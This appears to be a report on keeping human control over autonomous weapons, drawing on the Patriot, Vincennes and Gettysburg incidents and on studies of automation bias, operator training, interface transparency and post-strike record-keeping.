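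Some Patriot crews learned of the system's failures in combat, while it was loaded and surrounded by allied aircraft. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery. He described operators who saw incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles, and who wondered what was real.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The Board considered these engagements a substantial success. But it estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill somebody. With two million observations, for example, an error rate of one in a million would produce two such incidents.

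The Board found three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode performed very badly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack rather than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The Board wanted operators to have more control, which it said would require changes to software and displays as well as training.

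An Army board of inquiry criticised the crews' training for "rote drills" at the expense of high-level judgement, and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to Hawley, units also measured readiness by how well crews performed the drills. A crew that reacted fast and trusted the display would therefore have earned good marks for the habits that contributed to the deaths. Crews need procedural training for tasks such as setting up the launcher. But the correct answer in a drill assumes that the display is right, so a crew can practise for years without ever having to doubt the display.

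Better training might not have saved the three airmen. A working IFF reply would have stopped the system from classifying the Tornado as a missile, whatever the operators believed about the software. But the case does show that the operators had passed their course without learning about a weakness the organisation knew of.

The Army now trains crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaches them to query the system about how it classified a track. But by 2017, in Hawley's judgement, courses were still too short for such a complex job, and operators moved to other posts before they became proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

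### Trusting a system the right amount

Patriot crews trusted their system too much, but too little trust can be just as deadly. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

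Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance in the present conditions justifies. In the valley, operators should trust the munition more over desert than over farmland, and hardly at all in snow, where nobody has tested it. An operator who trusts the weapon the same amount in all conditions will trust it too much or too little in some of them.

A very good system makes calibration harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one, so an army that improves its recogniser may need to add more artificial failures to its operators' training.

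*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. The participants were 9,000 civilian adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries in North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults. Participants identified aircraft in a national-security scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Comparing their answers before and after the advice shows how much weight they gave it. The description of the adviser's competence also varied.

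Horowitz and Kahn found the curve they had predicted between people's background in AI (their combined knowledge, familiarity and experience) and their reliance on an algorithm's advice. People with the least background were slightly averse to the advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the described competence of the adviser also affected how people responded.

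This suggests that a short introductory course could turn sceptical recruits into overconfident ones. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through a course. It also measured knowledge of AI in general, and someone may know a good deal about neural networks but nothing about how a particular munition reacts to farm machinery.

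Horowitz and Kahn defend using civilians by arguing that relatively junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently. That may be true of the visual task, but survey respondents have no commander, have not been drilled to engage early, and face no missile that may be about to hit them. The pressures on the Patriot crews came largely from training and unit culture, and a civilian sample cannot show how those affect judgement.

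In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 (44.6 per cent) completed the survey, in a median time of 12 minutes. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier nine-country survey. The cadets were less likely to misjudge the advice, and their trust was better calibrated. This counts against the worry that military habits of obedience and speed necessarily make people defer to machines.

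Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of the difference comes from training. The academy selects its cadets, and those who answered were volunteers offered a small incentive in course marks. All of them attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The civilian survey was also about two years older, if not more, and ordinary people gained a lot of experience with AI in that time. Finally, cadets' answers to a 12-minute questionnaire don't show how a tired crew would perform on a night shift. The result is encouraging about future officers, but it is not evidence that any particular unit is ready to supervise a weapon.

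### Skills fade and software changes

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to take over when something unusual happens. But the routine work kept the operator in practice, so the operator gets less and less preparation for the hardest cases.

Patriot crews had an extreme version of this problem. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley adds that people who have been out of the control loop are slower to notice that something is abnormal and to respond correctly. Over months or years they may also lose the underlying skill, as pilots do when they rely too heavily on automatic flight control. The munition's operators could lose the ability to recognise a radar vehicle in a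 poor image. They could maintain it by regularly classifying images with the software's score hidden.

Simulators help, though Hawley warns that it is difficult to reproduce the extreme situations in which people have to intervene. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes a related gap between demonstrations and real use, with the example of self-driving cars that companies tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona. A simulator that contains only clear weather and working radios will prepare trainees only for those conditions.

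In a more recent shooting, a crew relied on equipment that had been failing for weeks. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea, hitting one, whose crew ejected and survived, and narrowly missing the other. People chose to fire, so the engagement was not autonomous, but their information about nearby aircraft came from automated systems. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the data link between ships and aircraft regularly went down and the IFF system had failed repeatedly. The investigation nonetheless found an "expectation and false belief" that both were working. For nearly 60 per cent of its time under way, the cruiser had been apart from its aircraft carrier. An official in the strike group complained that joint training had meant working through a list, with no chance to find out what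 did not work and try something else.

Software updates can make even good training outdated. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley's team watched soldiers prepare to test a new version of the Patriot software, which the Army had developed partly to fix the problems of 2003. The soldiers completed the training events but did not meet the performance objectives. During the test, conditions like those of 2003 recurred, and simulated friendly-fire incidents were still far too common. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than the current training standard provided.

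An update can make an operator's knowledge of the system outdated. If a version retrained to ignore water tanks starts to confuse grain augers with radar antennas, an operator who learned the old version well will look for tanks and may pay less attention to augers than a newcomer would. Before the new version flies, its users need a list of the cases that the two versions treat differently, and a fresh test on those cases. Training is harder still for weapons that keep learning in service. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) concludes that such weapons would require additional curricula to help operators form appropriate mental models and calibrate their trust. But a course probably could not keep up with a weapon whose behaviour changes between one flight and the next.

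### Judging a training programme

An inspector, or an investigator after a death, could ask five things about a programme.

| Question | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Have trainees seen the system fail? | Each has worked through every known type of failure, and has met others without warning | A slide that lists the failures |
| Is the simulation realistic? | Civilian traffic, jamming, dead radio links and other units, including units that make mistakes | A scripted exercise on an empty range |
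| Can trainees predict the system's errors? | Results on scenes they have never seen | A pass in a written test on the manual |
| Is the training current? | A retest on whatever the last update changed | A certificate from before the update |
| Can trainees refuse? | Exercises in which refusal is the right answer, and real refusals that nobody punished | A sentence in the regulations |

The question about predicting errors is the most informative, but a poor choice of scenes can easily spoil it. If the munition goes wrong in 15 of 100 typical farmland scenes, a trainee who knows nothing can score 85 per cent by always predicting that it will be right. If the examiner instead chooses 100 scenes so that half are failures, a trainee who makes the same prediction every time scores only 50 per cent. A trainee who spots 40 of the 50 failures and wrongly doubts 5 of the 50 successes scores 85 per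 cent, and this score does reflect knowledge. The examiner should report missed failures and false doubts separately, since they call for different remedies. The examiner should also tell trainees that the mix is artificial, or they may leave the course distrusting a munition that is right on 98 of 100 desert flights.

After the incidents of 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Surprises are the part instructors are most tempted to leave out, because they make exercises messy and lower the pass rate, so a programme that everyone passes the first time probably includes few of them.

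Authority to refuse is the hardest to verify, because nearly every army will say that its soldiers may question an unsafe order. The Navy's statement on the Gettysburg incident, quoted in Breaking Defense (2025), lists "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, alongside a lack of integrated training and of cohesion across the strike group. Backup means colleagues who speak up when someone is making a mistake. The battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. People are unlikely to interrupt a superior in combat if they have never practised doing so.

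### When training is the wrong remedy

Relying on training is open to a serious objection. If an army responds to every defect with a course, designers avoid the cost of fixing their product and the operator becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failures. The training certificate then serves as evidence that the operator knew the system's limits.

The Patriot record supports the objection. When early tests revealed problems with how people and the system worked together, the most common response was to call them isolated training issues that units could fix later. Hawley reports that most of the problems labeled this way were never addressed. He also traces the crews' errors to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Training could not have fixed some faults. It would not have told the Tornado's navigator about an IFF failure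 that the cockpit did not display, and the RAF's senior reviewer recommended changing the aircraft so that every such failure triggers a warning. After the Gettysburg incident, the US Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

An army can often tell the two kinds of problem apart by putting other well-trained crews through the same situation in a simulator. If 18 of 20 crews make the same mistake, the design or the procedure is almost certainly at fault. If only 2 make it, the problem may be how those crews learned or how the army selected them. In the valley, nearly every crew would fail in the eight seconds allowed, so retraining the operator would achieve nothing.

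Crews still need training despite this objection, because a crew that cannot judge when to intervene leaves the system fully automatic in practice. But after 35 years with Patriot, Hawley doubts that even a good crew can do what armies ask of it. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such a system, and he considers reliable supervision of a complex one, in many respects, an unreasonable demand. If he is right, armies should spend more of their training time on the people who make decisions before the launch. The commander had a whole day to choose the search area, and half a day of instruction on what the munition was known to misidentify might have been enough to keep it away from the farm.

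## During use: feedback to operators and commanders

However carefully the commander chooses the search area, nobody can know the day before what will be in it at 14:22. Once the munition is flying, people depend on feedback, the information that the system and the organisation return to them. They get most of it through an interface, the screens and controls they use to watch the system and send it commands. According to Puscas, an interface should let people observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and direct what it does.

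### What the screen should show

The table compares two displays for the munition in the valley. Both could pass as "understandable".

| Operator's question | Weak display | Useful display | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What mode is it in, and is it working? | "Active" | "Attacks without approval. Camera working. 18 minutes left" | Change the mode or recall it |
| What has it detected? | A red box on a map | The camera image beside a picture of the real radar | Look for differences |
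| How sure is it? | "Match 0.91" | "Where radars are rare, about half of such alerts are right" | Decide how hard to look |
| Is it inside its operating limits? | Nothing | "Farm building 60 metres from target: not permitted" | Abort without judging the image |
| Can I still stop it? | An abort button | "Abort possible for 8 seconds", then "Munition confirms abort" | Act in time and know whether it worked |

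The weak answer on certainty is the most misleading. A score of 0.91 measures how closely an outline resembles a stored profile, but many people would read it as a 91 per cent chance that the object is a radar. Where radars are rare, the real chance can be below 50 per cent.

The line about operating limits may be the most valuable when time is short, because the operator can read "not permitted" in a second or two without judging the image. The abort confirmation should come from the munition itself. A light triggered by the operator's button would repeat the mistake of the Three Mile Island panel, which showed only that a command had been sent.

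The commander needs less detail about each alert and more about the pattern across alerts. If the operator has aborted three of the last four attacks, the munitions are probably in the wrong place, and the commander should know that before launching a fifth.

### When communication is lost after launch

All of this requires a radio link. Hills or jamming can break it, and some munitions have none after launch. Without a link, the operator cannot see the alert or abort, so the feedback has to come earlier or later.

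Before launch, analysts could run the munition's recogniser on the latest reconnaissance pictures of the valley. If it gave the water tank a score of 0.91, someone could study the picture for as long as necessary and move the search area. This check would miss a truck that arrived after the pictures were taken. After the strike, pictures from another drone could show what the munition hit. That would be too late to protect the farm workers, but it might be in time to stop the next launch.

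When the link between a weapon and its operator is intermittent, the operator's screen should state in advance what the weapon will do if the link is lost. Puscas describes a US Air Force concept called "flexible autonomy", in which a system may take over more functions when its operator loses the connection. Without a warning, an operator might expect a munition to break off its attack when it will in fact continue alone. The screen should also show the age of the last image, because a frozen image of an empty road looks just like a live one.

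### USS Vincennes, 1988

Operators and commanders can misunderstand a situation even when the link works and the data are accurate. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. People decided to fire, so the engagement was not autonomous, but they relied on Aegis, a system that combines radar, displays and weapon control.

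Aegis also recorded its data second by second, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry could compare the recordings with what the crew remembered (US Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

| Time (UTC) | What Aegis recorded | What people reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, sending an identification code in a mode that civilian and military aircraft both use | Several people recall hearing of Iranian fighters |
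| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | An operator reads a military code on a separate display and reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. Someone says "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand in acknowledgement |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire. Some operators later recall a descent starting around here |
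| 06:54:05 | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | The captain, who has heard that the aircraft is descending and speeding up, turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | Missiles hit at 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | The ship's later report gives 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator had selected the airliner at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the separate display kept showing replies from the area around the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The operator would have had to move that area by hand to follow the airliner. The main Aegis system never linked the military code to the flight.

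The belief that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain. The console readouts showed its altitude rising steadily, and in the ship's own radio warnings crew members read out 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet over about three minutes. The inquiry suggested that the sailor calling out updates had misread the console, or had called out ranges that others mistook for altitudes. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a story unconsciously distort new data to fit it.

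In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, gives a different explanation. He writes that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he got a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link, but its timeline gives Cox some support. At 06:52 somebody on the Vincennes briefly selected track 4474, which was then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. That speed is very close to the 445 knots in the ship's report, while Aegis had the airliner at about 385.

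The layout of the displays made any such error harder to catch. The captain and the senior officers watched four large screens, which could show a track's position, course, speed and label, but not its current altitude. A crew member had labelled the track "F-14", so everyone watching the large screens saw the mistaken identification. The altitude, which might have cast doubt on it, appeared only on the small readouts at individual consoles.

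The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on the air-warfare officer. That officer had a console readout in front of them but accepted the spoken reports, and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

Aegis had the correct altitude, the consoles displayed it, and sailors read it out over the radio, but the person who decided to fire had heard the opposite. An investigator who finds the right figure in a log knows what the system held, but still has to find out who looked at it and how they interpreted it. Fogarty's team could reconstruct which buttons the console operators had pressed, but not what the captain had selected, because the team could not recover that part of the display data.

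The inquiry found no negligence and concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Those who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude alone would have settled the matter, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

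The inquiry recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a setting to make the identification display follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the words "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens and a way to separate crucial information from the rest. The defence secretary promised to modify the displays and announced no disciplinary action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

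Later summaries have reported some of this inaccurately. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe noted that the system could not identify aircraft types. Puscas describes the airliner as moving away from the ship, when it was approaching and climbing.

Better screens might not have been enough. Cox reports that a sailor checked the flight schedule and did not find the flight, partly because the control room was dark, the schedule crossed a time zone and the airliner had left 27 minutes late. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had a less capable radar but judged the aircraft to be civilian. He said nothing because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture. Other officers blamed the captain of the Vincennes for an aggressive approach that had taken the ship into Iranian waters.

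### Showing the system's reasons

When software chooses the target, people need to know what the software is doing and why, as well as facts about the aircraft, such as that it is descending. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which sorts this information about the software into three levels. They based it on the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next.

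For the munition, the levels might look like this:

- Level 1, current state and actions: "Turning towards vehicle 7. Attack in 25 seconds."
- Level 2, reasoning: "Outline matches a raised antenna. No radar signal detected."
- Level 3, projected outcomes and their uncertainty: "Blast will reach the farm building. Unknown whether anyone is inside."

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that did most to promote the model. Each participant played the operator of several uncrewed vehicles. In each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of something its calculations had not accounted for, such as the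 commander's intent or new intelligence.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, gives the accuracy figures. The first row below is calculated from the increases the review reports. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted for five right recommendations and three wrong ones.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions correct |
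|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Seeing the agent's reasons helped participants whether its advice was right or wrong. Information about uncertainty helped mainly when the advice was wrong, which is when a weapon's operator most needs help. Response time and workload did not change measurably, although earlier research had found that transparency increased both.

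The results are encouraging, but participants with the best display still accepted 19 per cent of the wrong recommendations. Their agent was wrong in 37.5 per cent of missions, so they had much more reason to check than an operator whose munition goes wrong in 2 of 100 flights. They had also received messages that could expose the agent's mistakes, whereas the operator in the valley may have only the image that the software misinterpreted.

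Follow-up studies had more mixed results. In one that Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a convoy with an agent's advice. They accepted wrong advice less often when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog on the route. When the display added the time of the fog report, the improvement largely disappeared, perhaps because participants could not tell what an hour-old report implied. In a route-planning study by the same research group, people with more information took longer at each checkpoint. In another experiment, participants' understanding was best when the display included predicted outcomes, and it did not improve further when the display added uncertainty.

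People's opinions of a display are a poor guide to its value. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found that performance improved when an interface showed uncertainty, even though the interface seemed less usable. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further. An operator who learns that the software is unsure should not trust it more, so this result does not count against showing uncertainty.

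### What newer studies add

Supervising several vehicles at once makes the problem harder. *FleetScape* (2026) tested a mixed-reality table on which pilots supervise a fleet of drones. Across three increasing fleet sizes, average workload rose from 4.17 to 5.83 to 6.33 on a ten-point scale. The pilots also felt less aware of the situation as the fleet grew, but their measured awareness of the mission's progress showed no clear trend. A pilot's sense of being in control is therefore weak evidence of how well the pilot is following the mission.

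*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, is more cautious about SAT-style displays than Mercado's experiment. It concludes that they improve understanding but can add workload and delay decisions. Both findings can hold if these drawbacks depend on how much time people have, a question that Bhaskara's review had left open.

One possible answer is to vary the explanation. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) proposes software for people who supervise autonomous ships from shore. Depending on workload, risk and the quality of communications, the software would choose between an overview, reasons, uncertainty, alternative actions and instructions for an emergency takeover. This is a design rather than a test result. An obvious danger for weapons is that a display that rearranges itself in an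 emergency gives the operator something else to work out.

The munition's operator has eight seconds to abort, which is long enough to read 32 words at four words a second, so the length of an explanation matters as much as its content. Chen and colleagues suggested that people under time pressure may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasons.

When operators have more time, a reason is useful if they can check it against something else. If the system reports a "raised outline beside a barn", the operator may remember that farms have water tanks. "Match 0.91 because the outline fits the profile" only restates the match, but it sounds like further evidence and could make the operator more confident in a wrong target.

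### Eight seconds

Whether the operator in the valley had a real chance to intervene depends partly on timing. Suppose the eight seconds run from the alert to the last moment an abort command can reach the munition in time. The other durations are invented but plausible.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert and turn to it | 1.5 |
| Read what the target is and where | 1.5 |
| Judge the image | 20 |
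| Press and confirm "abort" | 1.5 |
| Command reaches the munition | 0.5 |
| Total | 25 |

The steps other than the judgement take five seconds, which leaves the operator three seconds for a judgement that needs 20. The operator can therefore abort by reflex, but does not have time to judge whether there is a reason to abort.

A ministry can estimate how many wrong attacks such a veto would stop. In a hypothetical case, the link works 95 per cent of the time, operators notice 90 per cent of alerts, and they would recognise 80 per cent of wrong targets if they had enough time. If only 10 per cent of operators finish checking the target in time, the veto stops 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.10, or about 7 per cent, of wrong attacks. That is about one of the 15 wrong attacks in 100 farmland flights. If 90 per cent finish in time, the veto stops about nine.

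The munition could provide the missing 17 seconds by sending its alert earlier, but at 50 metres a second it would then be 850 metres further from the truck, and the image would be worse. It could circle once more before diving, but a real radar might drive off or switch on its defences in that time. Or it could attack only after the operator approves, so that a slow answer means no strike. It would then no longer be an autonomous weapon, and operators in a hurry might approve everything.

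Each additional munition an operator supervises weakens the veto. If one operator supervises four munitions, and each sends an alert every two minutes on average, a new alert arrives about every 30 seconds. If alerts arrive at random, the chance that another arrives during the 25 seconds needed to handle the first is 1 − e^(−25/30), or about 57 per cent. Operators who have enough time to handle one alert may therefore still have too little time in routine use.

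More time would not have fully solved the problem on the Vincennes. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats.

### Designing with the people who will use it

Engineers can find such problems before a weapon enters service if they use human-centred design, which fits the system to the way people work. Puscas describes it as a cycle of design and evaluation that begins before anyone builds the interface.

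1. **Study the task.** Designers watch operators at work and ask what they are trying to decide. Research on reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera": they cared about where it pointed, and much less about steering the aircraft. For the munition, designers might learn that operators first look for people and buildings near a target.
2. **Build a prototype.** A rough version that replays recorded flights is enough. Font sizes and colours can wait until the designers know which information people need.
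3. **Test it under stress with trained operators.** On the Vincennes, the guns were firing, the ship heeled over in a sharp turn, and people were shouting. A test in a quiet office would have missed most of that.
4. **Revise and test again.** Crews should be free to say that the design is bad, and designers should expect them to use it in ways nobody intended.

Tests of a display should measure what crews understand, because asking whether they liked it is not enough. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), the experimenters paused a simulation five times while participants supervised two ground vehicles, and each time asked them what they had perceived, what it meant and what would happen next. The same method would have shown whether an officer on the Vincennes knew that the aircraft was climbing. Pauses also interrupt the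 pressure the test is meant to create, so some runs should have none.

Suppose 20 crews face a water tank that the munition has mistaken for a radar. When the display shows only "match 0.91", 2 crews stop the attack. A second version adds a reference picture and a warning about the farm building, and 9 crews stop it. A third version also gives the alert 17 seconds earlier, and 17 crews stop it. The designers should also test the crews on real radars, because tests with the water tank alone would not reveal a display that leads crews to abort every attack.

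Interfaces can also give operators tasks during long quiet periods. Puscas cites suggestions that operators search for particular objects or investigate anomalies, but an expert interviewed for the study doubted that even a good interface would make a sudden event easy to understand.

### Oversight at machine speed

Some engagements are too fast for an operator to respond to each alert, whatever the interface. A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in about 17 seconds, less than the 25 seconds needed to deal with one alert in the valley, and an attacker may fire several missiles. Critics conclude that human oversight cannot be meaningful at such speeds, and they are right if oversight means judging each target.

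The usual reply is that people can exercise control by setting limits in advance. Puscas quotes a 2020 GGE report, according to which effective control need not mean direct, manual control and may include boundaries on the weapon and its environment. For example, a ship's captain could allow automatic fire only at objects that fly below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres a second. Flight 655, at about 4,100 metres and 200 metres a second, would have been outside both limits, so the crew would have had to decide whether to fire. People have more time to make that decision about an aircraft than about a missile. However, the automatic mode would also fail to fire at a missile that dives from high altitude.

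The reply is convincing for a ship in open water, where few civilian objects resemble a missile. It is weaker over farmland, where no simple limit on speed or height distinguishes a radar vehicle from a truck. Limits also depend on assumptions that can stop being true. The commander in the valley assumed that civilians had left, and the munition's software would not detect their return.

That kind of change is often slow enough for people to follow. If a second drone watching the farm road had shown two workers arriving at 14:05, the commander would have had 17 minutes to shrink the search area or recall the munition. Feedback about whether the original assumptions still hold can therefore be useful even where feedback about each target comes too late. If the munition cannot receive a new order, the commander has to authorise a shorter flight, because the reports about the farm get older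 during the flight.

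## After use: keeping records and reconstructing the engagement

At 14:50 an analyst looked at pictures of a burning vehicle and wrongly recorded that the strike in the valley had destroyed a radar. That was already the army's account when the hospital reported two dead farm workers. An investigator therefore starts with two conflicting records and has to work out which one to believe before asking who is responsible.

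### The records and who holds them

| Record | What it can establish | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Order, search area and time limit | What the commander authorised | Headquarters |
| Statement of limits, in that day's edition | What the commander could have known | Headquarters and the test unit |
| Settings file | The profile and threshold the operator loaded | Control station |
| Software and profile versions | Lets engineers rerun the decision | Maintenance unit and manufacturer |
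| Sensor images and scores | What the software compared, including objects it passed over | The munition, and the control station if the link held |
| Screen recording | Which alerts the operator saw, and for how long | Control station |
| Operator's commands | What the operator sent and what arrived | Control station and munition |
| Damage assessment, with the original pictures | Whether the pictures support the analyst's conclusion | Intelligence unit |
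| Medical records, fragments and witnesses | Who died, when and from what | Hospital, police and families |

The manufacturer may hold the only copy of an old software version, so the army has to secure access to it in the purchase contract. The screen recording matters because, as in the Vincennes inquiry, a log of the system's data does not show what anyone looked at.

It is easy to forget to record objects that the munition assessed but did not attack. If it scored the same water tank 0.70 at 14:09 and flew past, a difference in angle or light probably explains the attack at 14:22. A log of the attack alone would not show this.

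### Protecting the order of events

People who keep a log may have reasons to alter it later. Software can make changes visible by computing a short fingerprint, called a hash, for each entry together with the fingerprint before it:

Fₙ = H(Fₙ₋₁, entry n)

H is a function whose result changes completely if a single character of its input changes. Someone who edits the threshold in entry 12 from 0.85 to 0.95 therefore changes the fingerprint of that entry and of every later one. A person who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, so the control station should send its latest fingerprint to an office outside the unit after each flight. These measures don't make an entry true, and they would preserve the 14:50 damage report exactly as it was written.

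Clocks cause a more ordinary problem. Suppose the control station showed the alert at 14:22:05.3 by its own clock, and the munition logged the last moment for an abort as 14:22:17.3 by its own. The operator seems to have had 12 seconds. But the two machines exchanged a test message a minute earlier. The station sent it at 14:21:00.0 (t₁), the munition received it at 14:21:04.3 (t₂) and replied at 14:21:04.4 (t₃), and the reply reached the station at 14:21:00.7 (t₄). The munition's clock was ahead by

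[(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2 = (4.3 + 3.7) / 2 = 4.0 seconds

The last moment for an abort was really 14:22:13.3, so the operator had eight seconds. A disciplinary panel that compared the raw times would have concluded that the operator had 50% more time than that. The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions, which may not be true under jamming. In a networked weapon of the kind Sari describes in EJIL: Talk!, the sensor, the analysis program and the munition may belong to different units, and the investigator has to align the clocks of all three.

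### What is lost

A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it works as intended. One that finds no target may do so too, since the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS lists self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms among the measures of control. These mechanisms are meant to stop unexploded munitions from killing people months later, but an investigator can learn much more from a munition that deactivates itself than from one that blows up.

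Engineers can fit a recorder that survives the blast, but it adds weight and cost to a cheap weapon. Sending the evidence before impact is often more practical. A 200-kilobyte image takes 1.6 seconds to send over a one-megabit-per-second link, so the munition could send five images in the eight seconds after the alert. A thousand 100-byte lines of text would take 0.8 seconds. The munition should therefore send its scores, software version and warnings first, then the image that triggered the attack.

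If the enemy jams the link, even that fails. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that nobody can then verify what a drone detected or targeted, even after the strike, and that human control becomes an illusion. The warning is justified for the images, which may be lost permanently, but goes too far for the other evidence. The order, the settings file and the test results are still on the ground, and engineers can fly an identical munition past the same farm. They would learn what the software probably did, which may be enough to suspend the weapon's use but not to convict anybody.

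Secrecy can keep evidence from investigators even when all of it survives. Bo and colleagues point out that outside investigators depend on the state's willingness to share information, except when they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. An army has reason to hide a target profile, because an enemy who knew it could build better decoys. The army could still let a cleared expert from outside the chain of command examine the profile and publish the conclusion. If it had also deposited the log's fingerprint, a court that obtained the log ten years later could check that nobody had changed it.

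Routine deletion also destroys records. If the control station overwrites its screen recordings after 24 hours, the one from 14:22 will be gone before the hospital's report arrives. Preserving records only after someone complains is therefore too late. The station should keep all records from any flight that ends in an attack, regardless of the reported damage.

### The proposal on operational logs

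On 2 September 2026, Utrecht University's delegation proposed a record-keeping rule to the GGE. It wanted to add the rule to paragraph 47 of the draft, on internal mechanisms for investigation and reporting. According to the United Nations transcript, states would keep operational logs and similar material "sufficient to enable them to recount and review" how a weapon had worked.

The word "sufficient" ties the duty to a purpose, so a state that kept only launch times would fall short. But the sentence sets no retention period and gives nobody outside the state access to the records. It also covers only how the weapon functions, while much of what an inquiry needs is information about people. An army could keep every score from the valley and still discard the record of whether anyone mentioned the water tanks at the briefing. The British delegation's account of traceability at the same meeting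 was broader in one respect, since it covered a system's whole life cycle and the origin of its data.

Other delegations discussed the paragraph's scope. Ukraine considered the duty to investigate to be a customary rule that does not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Peru would have accepted "effective mechanisms" without the word "internal", which would have left more room for outside investigators. Mozambique wanted each state to decide how to implement the paragraph.

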